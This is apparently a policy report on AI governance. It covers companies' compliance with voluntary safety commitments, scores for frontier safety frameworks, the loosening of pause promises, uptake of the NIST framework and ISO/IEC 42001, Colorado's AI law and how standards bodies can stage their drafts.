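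OpenAI also paused training for about two weeks and began closely monitoring the training runs of its most capable models, which requires about 20 percent more computing power. A company would be unlikely to use that much extra computing power just to look compliant. The Commission's enforcement powers had taken effect 16 days earlier, but the incident is the more obvious cause.

### How far companies kept their promises

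*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) scored the 16 companies that had signed the White House commitments by July 2024. The eight commitments included testing by internal and external experts, protecting model weights, labeling AI-generated content and reporting publicly. The companies intended to follow them until regulations covering the same issues came into force.

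The researchers turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the original text. A company earned a point if public documents it had released by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent, although Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off.

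Companies did worst on protecting model weights. They averaged 17 percent across the commitment's three indicators, and 11 of the 16 earned no points. A company that scored zero may still have protected its weights, since the companies had promised public reports under only one of the eight commitments and have good reason to keep their security arrangements secret. Some of the companies also develop few models of their own.

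The scores could also make the commitments look more effective than they were. One indicator covers advancing AI safety research, which several signatories were already doing. The study can't separate what companies did because of a commitment from what they would have done anyway, so Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they did differently because of it. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, all scored at least 60 percent and took the top six places. But they include some of the largest and richest developers, so their scores may reflect their resources more than the group's influence.

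The second study, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), scored all twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere's lowest, at 8 percent. The study also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best commitment in any of the twelve frameworks on each criterion.

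| Part of the framework | Median score | Score from copying the best commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Finding risks | 16% | 47% |
| Setting limits and measuring risks | 17% | 39% |
| Safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The gap is largest for governance, where companies could borrow established methods from other industries. Yet most had not described a senior executive responsible for risk, and seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audits. All twelve scored below 25 percent on stating how much risk they would accept. Many used words such as "severe" without explaining how they would measure severity.

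These scores are low partly because the standard is demanding. The researchers worked at SaferAI, an organisation that assesses AI companies' risk management, and several of them had helped develop the model framework behind the criteria. They acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They assessed only what companies promised, not what they did.

Companies' own reports don't fill that gap. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), Anthropic and xAI reported that they had implemented most of their frameworks, while OpenAI reported that it was still implementing its own. But in 2026 the institute's expert reviewers found that xAI had no procedure linking its danger thresholds to decisions about model releases. A company can truthfully report that it has implemented its framework if the framework requires little.

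There is better evidence that some frameworks involved real safety work as well as paperwork. Bengio and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind added stronger protections to new models in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help someone make biological weapons. Anthropic turned on its third-level safeguards in May 2025, before SB 53 became law and before the EU's duties began, so no law required them. Anthropic says its framework led it to develop the necessary filters, though it might have built them anyway.

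### Who signed the EU code

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models are separate from the postponed duties for high-risk systems. The code of practice describes how a developer can meet the general-purpose duties until a harmonised standard exists. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show compliance in another way. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to the most capable models.

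Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the first to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. The major Chinese developers were not on the Commission's first list of signatories.

The next table compares these decisions with the grades that the Future of Life Institute's panel of seven experts gave the companies' frameworks in mid-2026.

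| Developer | EU code | Published framework | Grade for framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | Yes | B− |
| OpenAI | Signed | Yes | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Signed, as Google | Yes | C |
| Meta | Refused | Yes | C− |
| xAI | Safety chapter only | Yes | D |
| Mistral | Signed | No | F |

Whether a company signed the code is a poor guide to the quality of its published framework. Meta refused to sign but published a fuller framework in April 2026, and rose from sixth to fourth place in the institute's overall ranking. Its fuller framework is less surprising given that refusing the code doesn't exempt Meta from the AI Act or Californian law. Mistral may have given the AI Office a framework that the panel never saw. The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, so its grades should be treated with some caution, but that doesn't explain why Meta did better than two companies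 that signed.

The clearest change among signatories is in which risks they have written rules for. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework and left it to other company policies. Fortune (2025) pointed out that the EU had also changed tests for disinformation risk from mandatory to voluntary. But the final code included harmful manipulation, which overlaps with persuasion. OpenAI (2026) then published a separate Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how it meets the EU code and SB 53 and covers harmful manipulation. A company that had relied on the spring 2025 draft to decide which risks to drop would have had to reconsider within months.

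Anthropic made a similar split. In February 2026 it removed nuclear and radiological weapons and cyber operations from its voluntary framework, but its separate compliance framework covers all of them. At both companies, the legal documents therefore continued to cover some risks that the voluntary policies no longer did.

Little evidence so far suggests that the code has changed how developers test models. The Future of Life Institute found that almost no company had a truly independent review of its safety tests. For the main models it examined, no company had run trials to see whether people could do dangerous tasks better with the model's help. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, two months before the Commission's enforcement powers began, so companies may have changed their practices since.

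### Revisions that loosened earlier promises

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework to allow the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

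Fortune reported that critics objected to the clause. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the reviewer ailabwatch found the new version clearer than the old one but not much of a commitment, because it said too little about how well safeguards had to work. The conditions would make a sudden loosening embarrassing, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

Anthropic's revision of February 2026, version 3.0, went further. It dropped a promise, implied in earlier versions, to pause training or release if the company couldn't keep the risks acceptable. It also turned some future safeguards, such as security strong enough to stop a foreign state from stealing model weights, into recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised to publish a risk report every three to six months, along with a list of safety goals that it describes as public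 but not binding.

Anthropic gives three main reasons:

- Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which made it hard to persuade others to act.
- Governments had moved slowly, and the political climate had turned against regulation.
- One company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards by itself.

Firstpost reported that the company also mentioned "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider. The company argues that if it paused alone, less careful developers would take the lead and it would no longer be able to do useful safety research.

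In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that many outside observers concluded that Anthropic had broken its word. One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The institute reports that Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped promises to pause.

Williams and Freund are more sympathetic. They disliked the change at first but came to prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise the company wouldn't keep. They also point out that the old promise always had exceptions. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, and the second let it do so if a competitor was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. They still worry that other companies will copy the weaker promises but not the new reports.

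Anthropic gave up less than the headlines suggested, but it had let people believe that its promise was firmer than it was. Several developers now make their safeguards depend on what competitors do, which is a larger problem. If each one may relax when another does, a single careless company can lower the standard for all of them. Stelling and colleagues identified this risk before Anthropic's revision.

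Anthropic's complaint that regulation is absent is only partly accurate. SB 53 had taken effect eight weeks earlier, and the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models had applied since August 2025. But neither law requires every developer to pause at a given level of danger, the kind of rule that would have solved Anthropic's problem with competitors.

The revision also fits two opposite explanations of why the company had made the promise. If it was trying to head off regulation by regulating itself, it had less reason to keep the promise once strict federal rules looked unlikely. If it sincerely wanted such rules to bind its competitors, their absence left it bearing the burden alone. Its lobbying could help show which explanation is right, because a company that wants rules should campaign for them. Williams and Freund think Anthropic was taking some steps to do so, but fewer than it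 should have, given its own argument.

SB 53 may have given developers a reason to promise less. It allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, although Stelling and colleagues say it is unclear what counts as a violation. A developer can reduce its risk of fines by putting its legal obligations in one document and its more ambitious goals in another, as Anthropic and OpenAI have done. Neither company gives this as its reason, and $1 million is a small sum for either. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains that the voluntary framework may define catastrophic risk differently and doesn't depend on legal thresholds for computing power.

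Anthropic paused releases even after dropping its promise to pause. In November 2026 it halted the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). Its chief executive, Amodei, announced the pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), an essay that also proposes principles for AI legislation and lists steps the company has already taken towards them. Anthropic also plans to publish a policy on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

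Anthropic openly wants a rule and has paused releases before one is in place. The pause may persuade legislators that restraint is practical, and it may also lead them towards rules that suit Anthropic. For now, outsiders can't hold the company to the pause, since it can resume releases whenever it decides its safeguards are good enough.

### A text for lawmakers or a low legal minimum

Supporters of early frameworks argue that they gave lawmakers something to build on. Anthropic credits its policy and similar ones with informing SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU code. Anthropic is praising its own work, but Williams and Freund also describe the frameworks as a foundation for all three. SB 53 requires large developers to describe the thresholds they use to identify dangerous capabilities and the safeguards they apply in response, which is the same if-then structure as the 2023 frameworks.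 Legislators could also point to working examples when companies objected that such a document was impractical.

The opposing view is that the frameworks set the legal minimum at what companies were already doing. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, would have required reasonable care and outside audits. SB 53, which he signed exactly a year later, instead requires a company to publish a framework and follow it. The law specifies the subjects the framework must cover but largely lets the company set its own thresholds. A developer can therefore comply more easily if its promises are vague. The median framework scored only 18 percent in SaferAI's study, so this minimum may be low.

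The evidence supports the second view more strongly in California than in the EU. The EU code requires developers to assess four specific risks, and it led OpenAI and Anthropic to write rules on risks their voluntary frameworks had left out. Its safety chapter also generally calls for independent outside evaluators, which few companies had used before.

The Californian approach also does not mean that the early frameworks were harmful. Newsom had already vetoed the stricter bill, and California might not have passed any law without existing frameworks to copy. SB 53 also made it illegal for companies to ignore their published frameworks, whereas previously they risked only their reputation by doing so.

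But lawmakers could have required more by drawing on commitments that companies had already made. SaferAI calculated that a company that adopted the best of its competitors' existing commitments would score 54 percent, three times the median. Anthropic, whose framework scored highest, has since withdrawn its promise to pause. If a law had required the strongest existing commitments in 2025, it could have kept that promise in force and applied it to Anthropic's competitors too.

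## Uptake of the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001

Frontier developers wrote their own safety frameworks, but most companies that use AI can adopt an existing one. The two best known are the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, and the international standard ISO/IEC 42001. Both texts are final, but a company that follows them doesn't know whether later laws will accept the work.

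### What each text asks of a company

NIST published two drafts of its framework in 2022 and the final version in January 2023. The framework is free and voluntary. It sets out 72 recommended practices under four headings, called Govern, Map, Measure and Manage, as Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) note in *Unmitigated*. A company that sells software for screening job applicants might use it like this:

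1. Govern: name the people responsible for the software and list every AI system the company runs.
2. Map: write down what the software is for and whom it could harm.
3. Measure: test whether it rejects older applicants more often than equally qualified younger ones.
4. Manage: decide which faults to fix first and when to withdraw the software.

The framework doesn't set an acceptable level of risk. The company decides how large a gap between older and younger applicants is too large.

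ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and procedures through which an organisation oversees its AI. The organisation must assess risks, audit its own procedures and have senior managers review the results. The standard also lists controls, or specific measures, such as keeping records of where training data came from. The organisation must justify in writing why it has included or left out each control. An outside auditor can then check the system and issue a certificate.

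ISO/IEC 42001 lets a company choose which parts of its business the management system covers, and it sets no minimum accuracy for any product. Two certified companies may therefore have very different safeguards.

### How many companies have adopted them

Nobody can reliably count the users of the NIST framework, because NIST neither certifies nor registers them. In a survey, one company may say it uses the framework because it follows all 72 practices, and another because a manager has read the document. The number of potential users is large and growing. US Census Bureau figures cited by Saeri and colleagues show that 42 percent of American companies with at least 250 employees used AI by August 2026, up from 33 percent in January. Across American businesses of all sizes, the share was 22 percent.

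Certificates are easier to count, but the main source, the annual ISO Survey, has only just started counting them for ISO/IEC 42001. The 2024 edition covered 16 standards but not ISO/IEC 42001, according to GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025). The next edition was the first to include it and counted certificates valid on 31 December 2025, according to Global ACI's *ISO Survey 2025* (2026). The survey therefore can't show how quickly companies took up the standard in its first two years.

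The 2025 edition shows that ISO/IEC 42001 is still small beside older standards. Three standards, on quality, the environment and workplace safety, account for about 2.95 million of the 3.28 million certificates. All the others share the remaining 330,000 or so, and the information security standard ISO/IEC 27001 alone had 96,709 a year earlier.

Announcements from newly certified companies also suggest that certification was still unusual in mid-2026. The accounting firm Grant Thornton Austria called itself a pioneer in its country (*Verantwortungsvolle KI*, 2026). Snode Technologies, a cyber defence company, counted itself among the first in South Africa to introduce an ISO/IEC 42001 management system (*Snode achieves ISO/IEC 42001 certification for responsible AI governance*, 2026). Dynascale, which makes AI and workforce management software, was probably the first on the Isle of Man to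 be certified, according to Isle of Man Today's *Isle of Man firm secures ISO certification for AI governance* (2026).

All three sell to other businesses, which may ask for proof that a supplier handles AI responsibly. But companies that want to impress customers are also the most likely to issue a press release, so these examples can't show which sectors adopt the standard most.

Low uptake in 2024 and early 2025 may reflect a shortage of qualified auditors and accredited certifiers as well as companies' reluctance. ISO published rules for bodies that certify AI management systems only in July 2025, 19 months after the standard itself (ISO, 2025). BSI, which sells certification as well as writing standards, announced in November 2025 that it was the first certifier to hold both British and Dutch accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001. By then it was already describing the market as crowded.

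### What a certificate proves

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is stronger evidence than a company's statement that it uses the NIST framework, because an outside auditor has checked the company's management system. Dynascale passed a combined audit for ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 27001 with no failed requirements. That result is evidence of orderly procedures, but it doesn't measure how often the company's software makes a mistake about a worker.

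An auditor can confirm that a company tests its hiring software for bias, records the results and assigns someone to deal with them, but the company could do all of this and still decide that a large bias is acceptable. The Wi-Fi Alliance's laboratories at least tested the product itself, though they missed weaknesses in its encryption.

Good procedures probably help a company find faults, but a researcher could show this only by comparing errors between systems from certified companies and systems from equally careful uncertified companies.

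### Colorado's offer of legal credit

In May 2024 Colorado gave companies a legal reason to adopt both the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001. Its new AI law, *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (Colorado General Assembly, 2024), required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination by those systems. The law also created an affirmative defence, which lets a company escape liability for a violation if it can prove certain facts.

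The company had to prove that it had found and fixed the violation itself, through user feedback, an internal review or adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. It also had to prove that it otherwise complied with a recognised framework. The legal text quoted by IRMI, which publishes guidance on insurance and risk, lists the latest version of the NIST framework "and" ISO/IEC 42001. Read literally, this requires compliance with both, although the official summary refers to a single framework.

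The defence therefore rewarded testing as well as paperwork. It probably also favoured ISO/IEC 42001 over the NIST framework, since a company can more easily show a court a certificate than prove it followed 72 recommendations.

The credit never took effect, because the state kept moving the law's start date and then replaced the law.

| Date | Event | Planned start of duties |
|---|---|---|
| 17 May 2024 | Governor Jared Polis signs the law, with reservations | 1 February 2026 |
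| 2025 | Legislators fail to agree on amendments and only change the date | 30 June 2026 |
| 27 April 2026 | A federal court temporarily blocks enforcement | 30 June 2026, but in doubt |
| 14 May 2026 | Polis signs a replacement law | 1 January 2027 |

Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026) and Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026) give the dates of the delay and the court order.

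The replacement, Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), gives no credit for following either framework. It drops the duty of reasonable care and mainly requires disclosure and a chance to appeal. Developers must describe their systems' intended uses and known limits to the businesses that use them. Those businesses must tell people when an automated system materially influences an important decision about them, such as whether to hire them. If the decision goes against someone, the business must explain the system's role within 30 days and, where commercially reasonable, offer a human review.

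In November 2026, Colorado's new law was still due to start on 1 January 2027 (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine had warned in May that a legal challenge by the AI developer xAI could delay it (*Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026).

Companies that had prepared for the old law now had to redo some of their plans. The law firm Proskauer, in *What Colorado AI Law's Major Rewrite Means for Employers*, advised employers who had been preparing for June 2026 to shift their work towards the new duties. In the earlier worked example, a safe harbour made acting early cheaper by removing the cost of rework. Colorado shows a limit to that result, because its safe harbour was part of a pending law and companies had to consider the chance that legislators would withdraw it.

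### Whether the credit changed what companies did

No good evidence shows that the credit raised adoption or that the postponements lowered it. Supporters expected the credit to work, and the Cloud Security Alliance's *Colorado Artificial Intelligence Act Passes with Affirmative Defense Provision* predicted that the defence would encourage companies to invest in responsible AI. The certification firm Schellman (2025) presented ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework as ways to prepare for the law, which shows that certifiers used the law to find customers but not that customers responded.

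A rise in ISO/IEC 42001 certificates after May 2024, when Polis signed the Colorado law, would be weak evidence that the law caused it. The standard was only five months old then, so the number of certificates would have grown from almost nothing anyway. The companies in Austria, South Africa and the Isle of Man are also unlikely to have sought certificates because of a law in Colorado.

Colorado's law could allow a better test because it treated many banks and insurers as already compliant under other rules, which gave them much less use for the defence. If the defence encouraged certification, certification should have grown faster after May 2024 among Colorado employers and software suppliers than among these banks and insurers. The gap should then have narrowed as the law was postponed. A researcher would need certification data by date, state and sector to check this.

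The new law may encourage some companies to put off safety work until they receive a notice of violation, because until 2030 the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to correct a violation before taking it to court. Waiting is risky, though, because the attorney general doesn't have to offer the 60 days to a company that broke the law knowingly or repeatedly.

The detailed rules were also late. The attorney general's office published an interim draft on 6 October 2026, 12 weeks before the duties were due to start. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least 12 months after the final rules. Crenshaw objected that the office's offer to concentrate at first on "egregious and intentional violations" isn't binding and gives businesses nothing concrete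 to plan around. Banks and other groups also asked for more time, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*.

The Chamber has an obvious interest in delay, but its complaint about timing is fair where the law leaves details to the rules, such as what an explanation to a rejected applicant must contain. The complaint is weaker for record-keeping, which the law itself describes in some detail. Crenshaw also suggested phasing in the duties, starting with human review. This would at least bring forward a duty that directly helps people.

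### What the largest companies say about AI risk

Saeri and colleagues examined public documents from the world's 100 largest listed companies by market value and another 100 drawn at random from those ranked 101 to 1,000. The 539 documents included an annual report from every company. A language model marked passages that acknowledged any of 24 risks, such as discrimination or loss of privacy, and human reviewers checked the result for every company and risk.

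A company acknowledged a risk if it publicly recognised that the risk existed or was relevant, even if it described no response. Of the 100 largest companies, 68 acknowledged at least one AI risk. The published estimate implies that about 35 of the other 100 did too. Each of those represents nine companies, so the total for the largest 1,000 is about 68 + (35 × 9), or 383. The remaining 62 percent or so acknowledged no AI risk (margin of error 54 to 70 percent).

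The next table shows the average number of risks that companies in each sector acknowledged. It leaves out "other services", for which the study had only 11 companies.

| Sector | 100 largest companies | 1,000 largest (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Information, including software and telecoms | 7.1 | 3.8 |
| Computers and electronics | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Finance and insurance | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| Trade, transport and utilities | 2.6 | 0.5 |
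| Chemicals and pharmaceuticals | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Farming, mining, construction and other manufacturing | 0.6 | 0.4 |

If adoption of the two frameworks follows a similar pattern, it is concentrated among very large companies and those that sell technology. The study didn't measure adoption, so this is only a guess.

A company that doesn't disclose a risk may still be managing it privately, either to protect a competitive advantage or because it fears criticism if it is among the few to mention the risk. In the study, at least three of the 100 largest companies reported safeguards without acknowledging any risk, since 71 reported some measure to reduce AI risks and only 68 acknowledged a risk. The researchers may also have missed documents. They emailed 178 companies to ask for corrections, and 16 responded.

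The count can also be too high. Two of the three most commonly acknowledged risks are fraud and the use of AI for cyberattacks and weapons. A bank that warns investors about criminals using AI tools would count as acknowledging a risk, even if it had never examined its own lending software.

Companies also paid little attention to the dangers that experts consider most serious. Saeri and colleagues compared the results with risk ratings from 272 experts and found no link between how severe the experts judged a risk to be and how many companies acknowledged it. Of the 13 developers of general-purpose AI among the 100 largest companies, 11 acknowledged the risk of discrimination, but only two acknowledged the risk that AI systems might act against human goals. The sample covers only publicly listed companies, so it excludes OpenAI and Anthropic.

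These results don't show that companies were waiting for standards. The researchers collected most documents in January and February 2026, when the EU's duties for high-risk AI were due in August and Colorado's in June, but neither law required a general public statement about AI risks. Colorado's original law did require companies to publish a summary of how they managed known risks of discrimination. Companies acknowledged discrimination more than any other risk, which fits early preparation, but also simpler explanations, since discrimination was already illegal and widely discussed. The replacement law dropped the public summary, removing one reason to disclose.

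### Preparation for stricter rules, or a substitute

A general framework speeds up safety work if companies build on it when stricter rules arrive, and slows it down if they treat it as enough. The table compares the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 with the European standard EN 18286, which the Commission has now cited, to show how much work can remain after a company adopts a general framework.

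| | NIST framework | ISO/IEC 42001 | EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written for | Any organisation that develops or uses AI | Any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI | Providers of high-risk AI under the EU's AI Act |
| Main aim | Help organisations manage AI risks | Set up and improve an AI management system | Meet the Act's duty to have a quality management system |
| Formal benefit | None | A certificate, after a successful audit | Presumption of conformity with that duty |

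ISO/IEC 42001 was not designed to satisfy a particular law. Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2025) explain in *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* that the standards bodies' guidelines keep legal compliance out of such standards to avoid trade barriers. Harmonised standards address this with an annex that matches each part of the standard to a legal requirement. A provider that has only an ISO certificate must do that matching itself and defend it to the authorities.

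The different definitions of risk, one of the Commission's reasons for not accepting ISO/IEC 42001, also affect how companies assess their systems. The ISO standard defines risk as the effect of uncertainty, which can be good or bad for the organisation. The AI Act defines it as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. Suppose a company's hiring software wrongly rejects one good applicant in 50. The company might record this as a small risk because it still fills its vacancies, while an assessment under the Act would have to start from the harm to the rejected applicants. Companies using ISO/IEC 42001 are also supposed to consider effects on people, so a conscientious company would already have noticed this harm, but a less conscientious one would have to repeat much of its assessment.

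Other work carries over because any later standard is likely to require it. A certified company already has a list of its AI systems, people responsible for them, records of changes and some practice with audits. It would need most of these under EN 18286, and the records would also help it meet Colorado's new duties. ISO/IEC 42001 shares a structure with ISO's other management standards, so a company can add it to an existing system for information security, as Dynascale apparently did.

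Companies may stop their safety work once they have a certificate. Managers can show it to customers, and a buyer who doesn't understand the difference between certification and testing may never ask for test results. Certifiers have little reason to correct this misunderstanding. BSI advertises that certification can "strengthen compliance readiness", which is true of record-keeping but could lead a company to think it has little left to do.

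A company can follow an international reporting procedure without addressing its own risks. Under the voluntary Hiroshima AI Process, 24 organisations submitted the first reports on how they manage AI risk, but reviewers cited by Saeri and colleagues found the answers vague and hard to compare. The questions in the May 2026 revision are more precise, but a company could still answer them without naming any risk it faces. For reporting schemes, Saeri and colleagues recommend asking companies to state which risk each measure addresses.

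General frameworks probably speed up organisational safety work more than testing. This matches the European interviews, in which companies found it easier to document their development process than to decide which tests for bias would be acceptable. A customer can partly make up for this by asking a certified supplier which products the certificate covers, which controls the supplier left out and what its latest tests found.

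## How standards bodies can time and stage their drafts

Standards bodies can let firms read more of a standard early, tell them which parts are likely to last, and limit what they lose if those parts change. They can't make firms care more about the people their software affects. Lawmakers decide when legal duties start and whether early work counts towards them.

In the earlier worked example, the firm acted early only if its expected rework cost was below 5.9. Most ways of staging a standard are meant to reduce that cost.

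### Publishing the stable parts first

A committee can publish the parts of a standard its members agree on while they argue about the rest. The Wi-Fi Alliance did much the same when it built WPA from part of a draft. The EU is now doing this for the Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of connected products and software. The first standard came out on 18 November 2026, 21 months after the request. It sets general principles for managing security from a product's design to the end of its life, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. More than 30 standards are planned, and later ones will add detailed requirements for specific types of product.

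If a committee publishes its standard in parts, firms can build to the finalised parts without guessing what they will require. In the worked example, the firm saved 4.5 compared with waiting by first building what any version of the standard would need. Until the committee finalises those parts, the firm has to guess what they are, and it would do better to wait if it expected to spend more than 4.5 on correcting wrong guesses.

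The drawback is that committees agree most easily on general principles and record-keeping. A maker of smart locks can use the first cybersecurity standard to organise how it handles security flaws, but still won't know exactly which attacks its locks must withstand.

A committee can partly avoid delaying voluntary safety work by publishing test methods before pass marks. For hiring software, it could settle how to compare rejection rates for older and younger applicants before agreeing on the largest acceptable gap. Firms could then run the test and fix their worst errors, and the committee would learn from their results what gap is achievable. Firms with bad results might keep them private, though, which would make the gaps look smaller than they are.

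### Interim documents

Standards bodies also publish documents that need less agreement than a full standard. CEN has two main kinds. National standards bodies vote on a *technical specification*, but they may keep national standards that conflict with it. A *workshop agreement* needs only the approval of the organisations that helped write it. It lasts three years, and CEN can renew it once.

Since around 2000, makers of cash machines have followed a series of workshop agreements on the software interface that lets a bank's program run on different manufacturers' machines. This shows that an industry will build on an interim document that solves a practical problem, and that an interim arrangement can last for decades.

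Firms can rely on an interim document more than on a working draft because its text stays fixed for a few years. Customers can also name it in a contract. But following it doesn't currently give a presumption of conformity under the AI Act, so firms may still have to redo their work when the harmonised standard is published.

The main objection is that a small group could write a weak text and firms would then resist anything stricter. An expiry date reduces this risk if renewal requires a new review of the evidence, but it won't help much if the same firms decide whether to renew.

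### Working implementations before approval

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) gives a specification its highest status, Internet Standard, only once at least two independent implementations work together and are in wide use. It requires less at the first level, where most specifications stay. Before it gives a specification final approval, the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes standards for web pages, asks for evidence that developers can implement it. While developers try out the specification, the W3C can label a feature "at risk" to warn them that the feature may be removed without another full round of drafting.

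Building to a draft exposes unclear or unworkable clauses while the committee can still fix them. A clause that two teams have implemented is also less likely to change, which lowers expected rework for firms that start later. The first teams take more risk, but they gain influence over the text. That influence can be a problem. For example, early ML-DSA keys made it harder for the IETF to insist on a better format.

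This approach seems ill-suited to AI risk management, because two companies' risk procedures don't have to connect to each other. But a committee could require independent laboratories to get similar results when they test the same system. If one laboratory finds that hiring software rejects older applicants 5 percent more often than younger ones, and another finds 20 percent, the test method needs more work before any law relies on it.

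The European Commission's checklist for harmonised standards already includes whether tests are reproducible and can show compliance objectively, according to its reply to the Ombudsman. A trial between laboratories would check this directly instead of leaving reviewers to judge it from the text. The trial can't show that the test measures the right thing, since both laboratories could miss the same fault.

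### Early public drafts

In 2025 NIST began a pilot project to write "zero drafts" of AI standards, which are texts written before a standards committee has its own first draft. NIST collects ideas on a subject, publishes a text for comment and then offers the result to a standards body, which can change it freely. The first subjects included documentation of AI models and datasets, and methods of testing AI systems.

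A zero draft is too uncertain to justify building a whole safeguard. In the worked example, building one was justified only if the work had at least about a 92 percent chance of surviving. But a firm can use a zero draft to see which subjects the standard may cover and which records it might need. It can also object to a clause before a committee has spent two years defending it.

Some firms may mistake a zero draft for a preview of the final rules, especially when a government agency writes it. Clear labelling helps, but the agency's wording may still shape the debate more than later comments do.

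European drafting is much less open. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it must refuse access to preparatory documents because publishing them would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. It also argued that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Commission cites it, so court rulings on free access to the law don't cover drafts. Even if the Commission is right about the law, firms outside the committee have little to work from until the enquiry.

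### Safe harbours and transition periods

A standards body can give firms time to move from one version of a text to another. For example, organisations with certificates under the 2013 edition of the security standard ISO/IEC 27001 had three years to move to the 2022 edition. Legal protection is harder to arrange, because only lawmakers or authorities can promise to treat firms that followed a draft as compliant. Colorado's legislators withdrew a similar promise before it took effect.

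The next table applies both devices to the worked example, in which the draft has a 60 percent chance of matching the final standard. The third row assumes the firm already plans to rebuild its software during the transition, so adapting the safeguard adds only 10 to the cost.

| Protection for following the draft | Cost of redoing the work | Expected rework cost | Firm's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
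| None | 70 | 28.0 | Wait |
| Two extra years to redo the work | 57.9 | 23.1 | Wait |
| Transition that lasts until a planned upgrade | 10 | 4.0 | Act |
| Permanent safe harbour | 0 | 0 | Act |

Adding two years to a transition period makes little difference by itself, because the firm pays almost the same bill later. A transition works much better if the firm can make the changes during its normal upgrades. This should suit AI developers that update their systems often, as it suited the browser makers that replaced Kyber.

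A safe harbour could also let firms that followed the draft keep a dangerous weakness in their systems after the final standard corrects it. Authorities could still require these firms to make urgent safety corrections and to provide test results, not just a statement that they followed the draft. Each exception makes the protection less valuable to firms, so authorities should publish the exceptions at the start.

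### A fixed date or a conditional one

The Commission's November 2025 proposal tied the start of the AI Act's high-risk duties to the readiness of standards. Once the Commission confirmed that enough support, such as standards and guidelines, was available, the duties would have started six months later for stand-alone systems and 12 months later for AI in regulated products. Stand-alone systems would have had to comply by December 2027 even without that confirmation. Roccia reported in *A view from Brussels* that governments and the Parliament's lead negotiators preferred fixed dates, which the final law adopted.

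A conditional start date protects firms from having to comply before they have a text. But firms that act only to comply would probably wait for the Commission's confirmation. That would leave them six months, half the time that companies said they needed for a single standard. Companies on the drafting committee would also have a reason to slow it down, at least until the latest possible start date was close.

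The conditional date could have brought the duties forward. If the Commission had cited the remaining standards at the end of March 2027 and confirmed their readiness the same day, the duties for stand-alone systems would have started at the end of September 2027, two months before the fixed date. If it had confirmed readiness after early June, the December limit would have applied anyway.

A fixed date is easier to plan for only if firms believe it, and American healthcare providers had stopped believing theirs by 2015. Lawmakers could set a date and publish a rule for moving it. For example, each month's delay in citing the standard could push the start back a month, up to six months. Firms could then work out the new date without waiting for another political negotiation.

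### Fallback specifications

If a committee fails to deliver, the AI Act lets the Commission write its own technical requirements, called *common specifications*. Following them also gives a presumption of conformity. In its February 2026 reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission said it had no plans to write any for AI but would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. It might issue guidance to fill gaps in the meantime.

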